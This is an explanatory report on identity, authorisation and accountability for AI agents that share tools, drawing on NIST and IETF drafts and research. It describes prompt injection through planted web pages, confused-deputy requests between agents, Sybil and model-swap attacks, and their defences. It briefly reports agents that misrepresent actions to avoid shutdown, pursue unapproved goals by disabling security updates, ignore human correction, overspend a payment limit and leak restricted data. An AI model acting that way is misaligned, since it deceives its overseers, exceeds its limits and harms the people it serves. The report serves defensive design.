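# Trust and accountability among authenticated AI agents that share tools and permissions

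## What authentication settles and what it leaves open

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) that runs in a loop with tools. It plans a step, carries it out, for example by searching the web or editing a file, and uses the result to plan the next step. Unlike a chatbot, which leaves any action to its reader, an agent acts itself, so it needs permission to do things such as open a mailbox, change a database or put new software into service. An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose authority it acts.

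Agents often work alongside other agents. Sometimes one agent, the orchestrator, splits a job into parts, assigns them to others and combines the results. Sometimes agents are connected only because they use the same documents, calendars or code. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an analysis the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count any channel through which one agent affects another as a link, including messages and files that one agent writes and another reads. From consultations with a selection of companies, they conclude that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare in mid-2026. The main exception was programming, where commercial tools already start worker agents under an orchestrator.

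An organisation with many agents on one network has to decide how far each agent should rely on the others. In one arrangement, every agent proves its identity, and authenticated agents then trust one another by default, accepting each other's requests and outputs unless they have a specific reason for doubt. The organisation still checks what the agents do and keeps records so that it can trace any action later.

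Dividing work among agents would have little point if each agent had to redo the work of the one before it. A company issues badges, audits its books and can find out who signed what, so it does not need to re-verify every memo from its accounts department. Reid and colleagues think much of the comparison with human organisations holds, including narrow permissions for each role and a separation between whoever proposes an action and whoever approves it. But agents act faster than a supervisor can step in, a flaw in one agent's design recurs in every copy of it, and the threat of dismissal does not deter software. Agents also tend to treat a request from another agent as sanctioned, so they come to trust each other by default, often without anyone deciding that they should.

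### Five agents and a wrong number

Suppose a company uses five agents to change its own software. The intake agent, which is the orchestrator, takes requests from employees and assigns the work. The research agent looks up the facts the job requires. The coding agent writes the program, the review agent checks it, and the deployment agent puts it into service. They share a file store, a code repository (the archive of the company's programs) and a deployment tool, but their permissions differ.

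An employee asks for a new customer login page. The page should lock an account after 10 wrong passwords, but the research agent writes 1,000 into a shared settings file. The coding agent builds the page to use that file. The review agent confirms that the code reads the file properly and that the tests pass, so it approves the change, and the deployment agent ships it. Some weeks later, an intruder gets into several hundred customer accounts by trying passwords from a list of common ones.

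Nothing in this story requires an impostor. Each agent could have had a valid identity and stayed within its permissions throughout.

Something similar happened at lower stakes in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 model invented a 93-person contact list. As Reid and colleagues recount it, o3 asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that came across the file took its existence as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching, although humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. Better proof of identity would not have helped them.

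### Four questions about one entry

The research agent's entry in the settings file raises four easily confused questions: who sent it, whether the sender was allowed to, whether the content is correct, and who is accountable if it is not. Authentication answers the first by proving that a message or request comes from the holder of a given identity. Authorisation answers the second by determining whether that identity may perform a given action. In the case of the login page, the research agent sent the entry and was allowed to, but the content was incorrect, and nobody can yet tell who is accountable for it.

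*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, calls authentication "necessary but insufficient". A service may be able to verify which agent is calling but not whether that agent is allowed to take this particular action, for this person, as part of this task. This is because context can be lost at every stage a request passes through. A user makes a request in ordinary language, the company that operates the system sets policies and supplies credentials, an orchestrator breaks the request into steps, other agents carry out the steps, and a tool receives a concrete instruction. The tool may receive a valid credential and a command without the user's original request.

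Authorisation also leaves a gap. Surapani and colleagues point out that an ordinary permission to send email does not specify the recipient or the task. Similarly, the research agent's permission to write to the settings file allows it to enter 1,000 as well as 10. The company could add a rule that rejects any figure above 20, and probably should for a setting this well understood. But such a rule requires someone to know the acceptable range in advance, and the company uses a research agent largely to find out things that nobody has written down yet.

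Standards bodies keep most of these questions apart. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contains separate groups of questions for industry on identification, authentication, authorisation, auditing and prompt injection (the planting of instructions in text that an agent will read). It leaves open, among other matters, how to tie an agent's action back to a human authorisation so that nobody can later deny it. The paper has no heading on whether an agent's output is true. That is hardly a fault in a document about identity, but it means that such standards don't cover the case where a sender is entitled to write a number and writes 1,000 in the correct format, but the figure is wrong. The paper drew more than 600 formal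 responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference session notice. NIST plans a project to demonstrate identification, authentication and authorisation for agents.

### One log entry, four causes

The company's log might contain this entry: research agent, identity verified, permission to write confirmed, value 1,000 saved at 14:02. At least four different sequences of events could have produced it.

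The most mundane reason an authenticated agent can report something false is honest error. It may misread a table, or find no figure and fill the gap with a plausible one, without anyone interfering or any rival aim at work. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written jointly by six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, traces such inventions to training. Developers typically train language models to produce text that resembles what people rate highly, which is a different skill from recognising when a question is beyond the model's knowledge.

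Somebody may instead have deceived the agent through text it read, such as a web page about login security with a planted instruction to recommend 1,000. The agent would then have used its own credential and permissions to serve a stranger, a pattern that security engineers call the confused deputy.

In a third history, the agent is pursuing a goal that its principal never approved. Suppose the company also scores the research agent on how few customers complain about locked accounts. A limit of 1,000 would improve that score. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar case in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require restarts. In the same guidance, it warns of systems that misrepresent their actions to avoid shutdown or constraint. Here, "goal" and "misrepresent" describe patterns of behaviour and need not imply that the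 software has intentions as a person does.

Finally, the research agent may have had nothing to do with it. An intruder could have copied its secret key, connected to the file store and typed in the number.

Authentication helps only in the case of the stolen key. In the other three histories the research agent really did write the value, so even a flawless identity system would give the same result as a poor one. Authentication also protects only partially against theft. An agent typically authenticates by presenting a secret key or token, and the service confirms that it is valid. This keeps out anyone who lacks the secret, but not a thief who has it. Surapani and colleagues note that with the simplest keys, where possession is enough, the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised system or from a call triggered by planted text. Better credential formats make a copied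 secret harder to use, but they give no evidence that the agent chose its action for an authorised purpose.

Organisations can make theft much less likely. The Australian Signals Directorate blames keys that never change, are shared by several agents or are poorly protected, and recommends giving every agent its own cryptographic identity. The advice is sound, and the rest of the arrangement depends on it. But once people and other agents rely on verified identities, misconduct under a verified identity becomes harder to notice. The agencies illustrate this with an invented case in which a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, alters contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every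 action, so a monitor that looks for unknown agents would miss the attack. The case is not evidence of how often such attacks happen, but the mechanism is plausible enough.

The right remedy depends on which of the four histories is true. If a thief wrote the value, the company should cancel the key. If the agent misread a table, cancelling the key won't help, because the same agent will make the same mistake with a new one. If planted text misled the agent, the company should control what the agent reads. If the agent was pursuing a rival goal, the company should change what it rewards.

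Investigators need other kinds of evidence to tell these cases apart. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides the factors behind incidents into system factors (such as training data), contextual factors (such as a prompt injection) and cognitive factors (such as a misunderstood request), and calls for developers and deployers to retain activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools. For the login page, a copy of what the research agent read that afternoon might reveal a planted instruction. The agent's standing instructions and scoring rules might reveal a rival goal, and the machine the entry came from might point to a thief. An honest error is harder to establish. Unless the agent's working notes show the misreading, the company may have to infer it by ruling out the other three explanations.

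### Which agent, and who answers for it

When agents are involved, asking who is responsible raises two questions. Causal attribution means finding which agent, and which step, produced an outcome. Principal attribution means finding the person or organisation answerable for what the agent did. Reid and colleagues, who draw this distinction, treat the two as separate points at which an investigation can fail.

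An investigation can identify the agent that caused an error without establishing who is accountable for it. Suppose the company proves that the research agent introduced the wrong number. If that agent works through a service account that four departments share, the company may still be unable to establish who owns the agent. The reverse also occurs. The company is clearly accountable to its customers for all five agents, yet its engineers may be unable to agree on which one to repair. The research agent wrote 1,000, but the review agent, which the company installed to catch bad changes, let it through. The Australian Signals Directorate describes the same problem in a chain of planning, retrieval and execution agents. Because each agent works within a limited scope and the logs are fragmented, it is hard to determine which component or design choice led to a wrong payment.

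The four causes also make it harder to decide which principal an action should be attributed to. If a thief used the key, the natural answer is the thief, though customers may reasonably ask who was supposed to be guarding it.

Security engineers often use "principal" more broadly, for anything whose identity and authority a system has to track. Surapani and colleagues apply it to orchestrators, other agents and even tools. This broad usage works well for designing permissions but poorly for accountability. An agent cannot compensate a customer or lose a licence, so the chain of accountability has to end with a person or an organisation.

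### One organisation, several, or nobody in charge

How much of this a company can resolve depends on who runs the other agents. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three settings by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. It knows each agent because it deployed them all, and it can collect every log, cancel any key and shut any agent down. This makes singular governance the most favourable of the settings, yet everything that went wrong with the login page happened under it.

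Under federated governance, several organisations place agents in a shared environment with agreed rules. Suppose a company's research agent gets its security settings from an agent that a consultancy runs under contract. The company has to rely on the agreement, because it cannot inspect the consultancy's agent and each side's logs cover only its own systems. It also needs the consultancy's cooperation, or a court, to reverse a transaction or data transfer between them.

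Open environments have no central authority. The research agent might take its figure from an unknown agent on the internet, or from a tool in a public directory that anyone can add to. Reid and colleagues assume distrust by default in these environments. They treat voluntary standards and public infrastructure as the only shared baseline, and describe much of that infrastructure as immature. No one has the authority to issue identities to every agent, so an agent that misbehaves under one identifier can return under another.

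Control therefore weakens from the first setting to the third, and so does the case for default trust. A company can also move from one setting to another without noticing. If a customer or supplier starts using an agent on their side of a conversation, the company no longer governs the whole system. Even inside one firm, divisions with their own authority and interests can relate to each other roughly as separate organisations would. Booth and colleagues limit their proposed NIST project to enterprise uses, where an organisation has more control over its agents and a better view of them, and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later work.

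## Giving each agent a traceable identity

When the research agent saved the number 1,000, the company's log recorded the agent's identity as verified. How much an investigator can conclude from that depends on how the agent got its identity, who else could have used it, and what the identity refers to.

### From registration to expiry

An agent's identity begins with an entry in a register. The company gives the research agent an identifier and records its purpose and the person or department that owns it. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST blog post, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo recommend tying the agent's identifier, credentials and permissions to the user or system that operates it.

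The agent then needs to prove that it is the registered one, usually with a digital signature. The software that runs the agent generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can give to anyone. It uses a standard formula to compute the signature from the message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, and the check fails if someone changes a 10 to 1,000 on the way. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. A valid signature therefore shows that the signer held the private key and that the message has not changed since it was signed. The private key should be kept in the software around the language model, where the model can't read it, because someone could otherwise trick the model into printing it.

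An impostor can make a public key in a fraction of a second, so an authority that the other agents already accept, such as the company's identity server, signs a statement, called a certificate, that this key belongs to the research agent. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, describe a prototype whose certificates have six fields: the agent's identifier, its organisation, its role, the issuer, the validity period and the issuer's signature. They left out attributes that other proposals include, such as a trust level, because none of their checks would have used them. They compute the identifier from the public key, so an agent can't simply claim another agent's identifier.

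For everyday requests, the agent usually gets a token, a small signed file, from the identity server and attaches it to each request. The token should last as long as the work does. Many agents exist only briefly, but NIST describes developers giving them long-lived keys, often because that is the fastest way to get a prototype running, and leaving those keys in configuration files and logs.

A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, and proof of possession can make the token useless. The server writes a fingerprint of the agent's public key into the token. With each request, the agent signs a note containing the address it is calling, the time and a number it never reuses, and the tool checks the note against the fingerprint. Someone who copies the token from a log can't sign the note without the agent's private key. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) works this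 way, and NIST expects it to mitigate many kinds of token theft. It does much less against an intruder who controls the machine and can make the agent's own software sign. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

When the research agent calls the file store, the store checks the issuer's signature, the expiry time, whether the token was meant for this store, the signed note, and whether the company has cancelled the identity. If the recipient is another agent, the software around that agent should run the same checks before passing the message to its model. Nguyen and Husain timed their own identity and certificate checks at about 0.15 milliseconds on a single machine, so computing time is little reason to check only at the start of a session.

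When its token expires, the agent must request a new one from the identity server. Each renewal gives the company a chance to notice that the agent's owner has left or that the project has ended.

### A delegated token for the login page

A token that identified only the research agent would leave out the employee who wanted the page and the orchestrator that assigned the work. OAuth, the framework behind many of the screens where people let one app use their data in another, has an extension that allows a token to identify all three. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a way to trade one token for another as a job moves from service to service. The specification comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

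Suppose the employee is called Dana. The intake agent takes her request and hands the research to the research agent, along with a token for the job. Before writing to the file store, the research agent sends two things to the identity server. The first, the `subject_token`, is the token it has just received, and it identifies the person on whose behalf the agent is asking. The second, the `actor_token`, is the research agent's own credential. The server validates both, consults its policy and issues a new token with contents like these:

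```json
{
  "iss": "https://identity.company.example",
  "aud": "https://files.company.example",
  "exp": 1793628300,
  "scope": "settings:write",
  "sub": "dana@company.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "research-agent/run-4821",
    "act": {
      "sub": "intake-agent/run-1907"
    }
  }
}
```

The top-level `sub` field identifies Dana, the user. The outer `act` field (short for "actor") identifies the research agent, which is acting now, and the `act` field nested inside it identifies the intake agent, the orchestrator that acted before. A longer chain would have more nested `act` fields, with the earliest actor innermost. The remaining fields give the issuer (`iss`), the one service that should accept the token (`aud`), the permission (`scope`) and the expiry time (`exp`), which is 14:05 that day, written in seconds since the start of 1970.

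Dana's original token can include a `may_act` field that identifies a party allowed to act for her, so the server can refuse an agent she never authorised. The server can also require whoever requests the token exchange to authenticate. Jones and colleagues warn that without this requirement, anyone with a stolen token could exchange it for others.

If the research agent leaves out the `actor_token`, the new token identifies only Dana. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, because the file store can no longer distinguish the agent from the person. The log would show that Dana saved 1,000 at 14:02. Running an agent under an employee's own computer account, which NIST describes as a common and convenient way to deploy one, has much the same effect.

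A shared service account loses even more information. Suppose all five agents used a single software login called `build-bot`. The token would then contain `"sub": "build-bot"` and no `act` field, so it wouldn't identify Dana, the intake agent or the research agent. The log wouldn't show which of the five agents had written the number. The company couldn't cut off one agent without stopping the other four, and each agent would have the permissions of all five. To find out what happened, investigators would have to compare timestamps with each agent's working notes, if anyone had kept them.

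Even the full token has weaknesses as a record. Under the specification, the file store may base its decision only on the top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", so the store can't refuse the write on the grounds that the intake agent is untrusted. The history is also only as reliable as the servers that wrote it. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a draft proposal by Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), points out that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving, extending and validating the chain over several exchanges. Two companies could both comply with the RFC even if one dropped the intake agent from the chain.

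The chain also tracks who passed on authority, so it can leave out an agent that influenced the work. When the coding agent builds the page, its token lists Dana, the intake agent and the coding agent itself. The research agent is missing, although its number ends up in the code, because the two agents were connected only through the settings file. To trace the number back to the research agent, the company needs the file store's record of who wrote it.

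### What the identifier should name

Suppose the company was running six copies of the research agent that afternoon, and one of them opened a web page containing a planted instruction. If all six sign in as "research-agent", the company can't tell from the log which copy was misled, so it would have to stop them all and search every transcript. Each running instance therefore needs its own identifier, such as `run-4821` in the token above.

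Sharif (2026) argues in *Agent Identity Framework*, another draft, that OAuth falls short because it "authenticates the container." Its audit trail identifies the registered application, and withdrawing access affects the whole application instead of one agent running inside it. This is a fair criticism of how people normally use OAuth, but the format is more flexible. An `act` field can hold an instance identifier if the server issues one, though there is no agreement that servers should.

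Standards groups have started to discuss agent identity. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports on a joint session of the OAuth and workload identity groups at the IETF's November 2026 meeting. They discussed, among other things, how imprecisely people had distinguished a piece of software from a particular instance of it. This distinction matters more when agents create subagents, because a service then has to decide what it needs to know about a newly created subagent.

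An agent's identity should name the running instance, and the register should link that instance to its model, configuration and operator. None of these works well alone. Thousands of unrelated customers may use the same model, and the operator's name covers all five agents. A fingerprint of the prompt and configuration changes whenever someone corrects a typo, and all six copies would share it. The instance name `run-4821` is meaningless by itself a month after the run has finished. Not every service needs to see all these details. Flanagan doubts that everyone in a transaction needs the same information, and identifying agents in more detail reduces the privacy of the people who use them.

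### Checking what runs behind the key

Replacing an agent's model or rewriting its instructions does not change its key, so the modified agent keeps signing valid requests under the old identity. Attestation is meant to detect such changes. The software reports what is running, and a checker compares the report with an approved version.

With Nguyen and Husain's software package, an organisation writes the approved model, the tool list and a fingerprint of the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) into the agent's identity token. Each request includes a signed report of what the agent is currently running, and the receiving organisation compares this report with the token. Nguyen and Husain found no other open-source tool that lets one organisation check another's agents this way.

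Their experiments used a simpler version, in which one program simulated all the organisations and directly compared the running configuration with the approved one. The researchers ran 14 kinds of attack against agents built on five older, mostly small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote each attack in five wordings and ran each wording three times per model, making 75 trials per attack. A panel of five models judged whether the defences had stopped the attack. The researchers then switched on the checks one group at a time.

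Identity and certificate checks alone never stopped an attack that secretly swapped the agent's model, because the replacement worked normally and nothing looked wrong. Adding attestation stopped every swap, and it raised the share of attacks stopped from 81% to 100% for tampered tools and from 27% to 100% for altered system prompts. Because the attestation checks are plain comparisons in code, the age of the models matters less than it would for a defence that relied on the agent's judgement.

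Attestation did not reduce the rate for prompt injection, which stayed at about 52%. This is expected, because a planted web page doesn't change the approved model, tools or system prompt. The reports in the released package also come from the machine that hosts the agent, so an intruder who controls that machine can falsify them. A company that rents its model from an outside provider generally has to rely on the provider to say which version is running.

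For the login page, a clean attestation report would make it less likely that a tampered agent caused the 1,000. It would not rule out a misread table or a planted instruction, and it would not reveal a badly chosen goal. If the company had approved the rule that scored the agent on customer complaints, attestation would only confirm that the rule was in place.

### Identities inside and between organisations

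Within a single organisation, the natural starting point is workload identity, which engineers developed for ordinary programs. Under SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identity, a service on each machine checks details of a program when it starts, such as the account it runs under, and issues it a short-lived certificate, so nobody has to copy a secret into a configuration file first. NIST lists SPIFFE and OAuth among the mechanisms that enterprises can already use for agents. But copies of the same program often share a SPIFFE name, so the company has to add something to tell six research agents apart.

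Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google for communication between agents, relies on a published description called an Agent Card. A consultancy that offers a research agent can put the card at a known web address, listing the agent's name, provider, skills and accepted login methods, and can sign it. The signature lets a company using the agent confirm that the consultancy published the card and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show that the agent is good at the listed skills. Because the card describes a service that may have many running copies, a message from one of them still needs its own credential, such as an OAuth token.

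Decentralised identifiers work without a central registrar. The agent's owner creates the identifier, which points to a document listing the agent's public keys. Other parties can then issue verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about the holder. For example, an industry body might certify that the identifier belongs to a licensed consultancy. The agent can present these credentials to any organisation, which is useful when the two share no identity server, but the organisation still has to decide whose signatures to trust.

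Traceable identity schemes for agents are at an early stage. In April 2026, a firm called Vouched showed a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, a proposed scheme with agent identities, delegation credentials and audit trails. According to the minutes (W3C, *CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07*, 2026), the group was also enforcing a ban on non-human agents on its mailing list so that it could attribute every message to an individual.

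Whichever format the consultancy picks, the company has to judge a credential it did not issue. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), also a draft, notes that two organisations will generally have no prior agreement covering their particular interaction. Nguyen and Husain assume that the organisations have at least exchanged the public keys of their certificate authorities. Each authority then certifies only its own organisation's agents, and neither side has to accept a shared higher authority. This suits partners who know each other but helps less with an unfamiliar agent from the open internet.

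### Impostors and cheap identities

Credentials work well against an outsider who claims to be one of the company's agents. In the same experiments, the system without defences stopped an attacker with no credentials in 20% of trials, and only because the model happened to refuse. Once the system required a key, it stopped every attempt. Attackers who had a working key but a certificate from an unrecognised authority failed 56% of the time before the system checked certificates and every time afterwards. Nguyen and Husain did not test a thief who has a real certificate but not its private key. They argue that the signature check would stop the thief, which seems right.

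A harder problem is the Sybil attack, in which one party creates many new identities to outvote or outnumber the others. John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, analysed it in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). The name comes from a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities.

Douceur considered a network with no central authority, in which members can only test one another, for instance with puzzles that take computing effort to solve. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member can solve ten puzzles at once and pass as ten members. If the tests are not simultaneous, the attacker can solve them one after another and pass as any number of members. Letting existing members vouch for newcomers also fails once the attacker has enough accepted identities to vouch for the rest. Douceur concluded that, without a central authority, an attacker can always pose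 as multiple members, except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination among members.

Inside a company, the register serves as the central authority, as long as agents can't add to it freely. This is a concern with orchestrators that start their own workers. Suppose two review agents must approve each change, and the intake agent is allowed to register new reviewers. A faulty intake agent could create two reviewers with instructions to approve everything, and both would have valid credentials. The company should let only people register reviewers, or at least not count agents created by the same orchestrator as independent.

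A partner organisation can also issue as many identities as it likes. In Nguyen and Husain's design, the receiving organisation rejects any certificate issued to an agent outside the issuer's own organisation. The consultancy could still create a thousand agents, but all of them would be identifiable as the consultancy's, and the company could limit or refuse them as a group. In an open environment there may be no such organisation to hold responsible, so the company learns very little from seeing that a new identifier has no complaints against it.

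### Where the standards stand

By late 2026, there were standards for the building blocks of agent identity, but mostly not for how agents should use them. NIST had only reached the stage of design advice. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on NIST's website on 27 October, set out ten principles. According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have an identity that is distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles.

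The wider project is still at the planning stage. In mid-November, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page at NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), still listed it as soliciting comments, with a draft project description yet to come. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies now have to use for AI.) The February concept paper concentrated on enterprises, but Galluzzo has since said that NIST will look at consumer uses as well, at a conference covered in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. He also said that more respondents favoured adapting existing standards than starting afresh.

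Much of the activity at the IETF consists of individual drafts, which are not standards. People can submit a draft without the IETF's endorsement. It expires after six months at most unless someone updates it, and it includes a notice that others should cite it only as work in progress. RFC 8693, by contrast, is a Proposed Standard that received public review, represents the consensus of the IETF and has its steering group's approval. Sharif's framework and the proposal from Prasad and colleagues have no such backing. The latter is labelled "Standards Track", but this is only its intended status. The same is true of McGuinness (2026), *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, which proposes a consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. That version expired on 1 November.

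In May, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested an IETF session on how to audit agents that act for users across several services. The IETF declined the request in July, but Flanagan reports that a session under that name took place at the November meeting in San Francisco. It was a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF uses to find out whether a problem deserves a working group. A related draft, *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), aims to let investigators reconstruct the whole chain from a user's intent to the final action, including delegations that change along the way.

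Many tools that agents use do not check identity. In April 2026, Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside services. He found that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity verification, message signing or protection against replayed requests. His draft also proposes a secured version of the protocol, so an independent count would be more credible. If the figure is roughly right, a company could give each of its agents a sound identity that few outside tools would check.

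## Limiting and withdrawing permissions

The research agent isn't permitted to deploy software, but the deployment agent is. If the research agent asks the deployment agent to deploy a change and it complies, the research agent has in effect deployed software. When agents can request work from one another, what each can do depends on the permissions of every agent that will act on its requests, so a fault in one agent can lead to an action by another.

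### A compiler that overwrote the billing file

This is another example of the confused deputy problem. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gave the problem its name and describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that turns written code into something the machine can execute. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so Tymshare's engineers gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records.

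Customers could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there. It did, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The customer had no right to change that file. The compiler did, but only so that it could write its statistics, and it could not indicate whether a given write was for Tymshare or for the customer. Hardy found fault with each obvious fix. Blocking the compiler from writing anywhere in the system directory would also block people with a legitimate reason to put output there. A list of sensitive files would need a new entry whenever someone added a file. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two.

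Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a resource and gives its holder permission to use it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name. A customer without access to the billing file has no capability for it to give. The compiler holds a separate capability for the statistics file and uses it only for statistics.

### A correctly authenticated request

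Suppose the research agent reads a web page with a planted instruction to restore an old version of the login page that has a known flaw. It asks the deployment agent to ship that version. The request's valid signature shows that nobody altered the message, and the deployment tool accepts the deployment agent's valid credential. Every identity check passes because both agents are who they claim to be, but nobody has checked whether the research agent is allowed to have software deployed.

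*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy using a set R of permitted (party, resource) pairs. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it uses a resource for a user, and (agent, resource) is in R but (user, resource) is not. In the paper's example, an employee who has logged in properly but may not open the personnel database asks an assistant for everyone's salary. The assistant uses its own permission to open the database and answers.

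Agents are harder to protect than Hardy's compiler. Surapani and colleagues point out that a language model's decisions vary with the wording of its input, and that a harmful request can arrive inside an ordinary email or document. Reid and colleagues describe a variant in which an agent that lacks a permission launches a new agent that has it and delegates the job to the new agent.

Agents can disclose restricted information even without an attacker. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a company in which an employee's assistant passes a legitimate planning question to a specialist agent in human resources, finance or security. The specialist can read information that the employee isn't allowed to see. Across 90 runs with ten models, restricted information reached the employee in 70. Each model failed in between 11% and 100% of its runs. The specialist had a channel for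 asking what the employee could see, but never used it for that. The assistant rarely stopped a disclosure, passing on 70 of the specialists' 73. Performance ratings reached the employee in 21 of the 30 human resources runs, but pay never did.

The researchers then changed the workflow so that the delegated request included the employee's permissions. In 20 new runs with one model, the employee received a response every time and never received restricted information. Twenty runs are too few to establish a precise failure rate. A better reason to expect the fix to work elsewhere is that ordinary software can enforce the permissions included in the request, whatever the model does.

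### The intersection rule

*DelegateGuard* (2026) traces such failures to delegation without attenuation, in which an agent given part of a job receives more permissions than that part requires and keeps them after finishing it. Suppose a user asks an orchestrator to summarise a confidential contract, and the orchestrator hands the formatting to a worker agent. The worker needs access to the summary but not the contract, and only until the formatting is done.

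Attenuation has a simple mathematical form. Let p₀ be the person who started the job and p₁ to pₖ the agents that the job has passed through, and let A(p) be the set of actions that p may take. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposed design for governing agents, defines the authority at the end of the chain as the intersection of these sets:

A(chain) = A(p₀) ∩ A(p₁) ∩ … ∩ A(pₖ)

An action is permitted only if every member of the delegation chain has permission to take it. Adding an agent can therefore shrink the set of permitted actions but never enlarge it. If no permitted actions remain, the work stops. The chain should begin with a grant of permission from a human, and *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires cryptographic evidence linking every later step to that grant.

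Suppose the company has assigned these permissions:

| | Change login settings | Change payment settings | Deploy login page | Deploy payment page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Intake agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Research agent | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Deployment agent | No | No | Yes | Yes |

When Dana's request passes through the intake agent to the research agent, the only permission all three share is to change login settings. So the research agent can't change payment settings during this job, although it could for someone else. When the intake agent later asks the deployment agent to release the finished work, the shared permission is to deploy the login page, so the job can go ahead.

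If the research agent asks for the deployment itself, the chain runs from Dana through the intake and research agents to the deployment agent. The research agent has no deployment rights, and the deployment agent can't change settings. The two agents have no permissions in common, so the deployment tool refuses the request however persuasive it is.

This works only if the tool applies the intersection. Besanson warns that a tool may instead accept the last agent's own credentials, which would reintroduce the confused deputy problem. The company can have its identity server issue a narrower token at each handoff. Or it can use macaroons, which are tokens that let any holder add a restriction, such as an expiry time or a single recipient, but let nobody remove one. An orchestrator can narrow a macaroon without contacting the server, but Surapani and colleagues note that this helps only if the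 receiving tool can interpret the restriction.

The intake agent is an orchestrator and part of every chain, so under this rule it must hold deployment rights for the deployment agent to use them. An orchestrator therefore tends to accumulate the permissions of all its workers, which makes it the most damaging agent to compromise. The company can reduce this risk by separating the right to pass on a permission from the right to use it, for example by having the deployment tool reject any request that comes directly from the intake agent.

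Besanson proposes that each agent inherit the prohibitions of the agent that called it, so that prohibitions accumulate along the chain while permissions shrink. Otherwise, if the research agent must not send customer data outside the company, it could get around the rule by handing the data to a translation agent that has no such rule. Besanson calls this constraint laundering. If the translation agent lacks the information to apply an inherited rule, for instance because it can't tell which records belong to customers, the check has to happen at the last point in the chain where that information is available.

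### Harm inside the overlap

The intersection rule would not have stopped the research agent from writing 1,000 in the login settings, because Dana, the intake agent and the research agent were all allowed to change those settings. Only a cap on the figure, set in advance, would have put that entry outside their shared permissions.

The rule also covers only the agents through which authority passed. The research agent was not one of them when the deployment agent released the page, but its number still went into service. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend tracking where information came from as well as who gave authority to whom. Information-flow control does this by labelling data by source and restricting what the labelled data can influence. The company could label every figure from the web as unverified and require someone to confirm it before deployment. This might have caught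 the 1,000. But a research agent gets most of its material from outside, so people could end up confirming nearly everything it writes.

Several permitted actions can also add up to a forbidden result. Ma and colleagues ran another simulation in which customer-service agents could each pay a customer up to $20 without approval, but the company as a whole could pay each customer no more than $40 per quarter. In one run, payments of $15, $20 and $5 used up the quarterly limit. The billing agent then looked up the total and paid another $10. A fourth service agent saw that the total was $50 and paid $15 more. The agents exceeded the quarterly limit in 47 of 60 runs, although no single payment was over $20. Under stronger pressure to meet performance targets, they made larger payments and checked the payment history less often.

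The company needs a shared counter, and each agent has to reserve an amount from it before paying. Otherwise two agents could both see $20 left and both spend it. Intersecting the agents' permissions wouldn't prevent this, because each agent is entitled to make its own payment. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) adds that a retry must carry the same identifier as the original attempt. Without it, an agent that gets no reply and tries again could reserve or pay the money twice.

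Information can add up in the same way. An assistant allowed to read a person's calendar, location and email can work out relationships that none of the three reveals alone. Surapani and colleagues consider limiting such combinations one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation.

### Roles, capabilities and checks at every call

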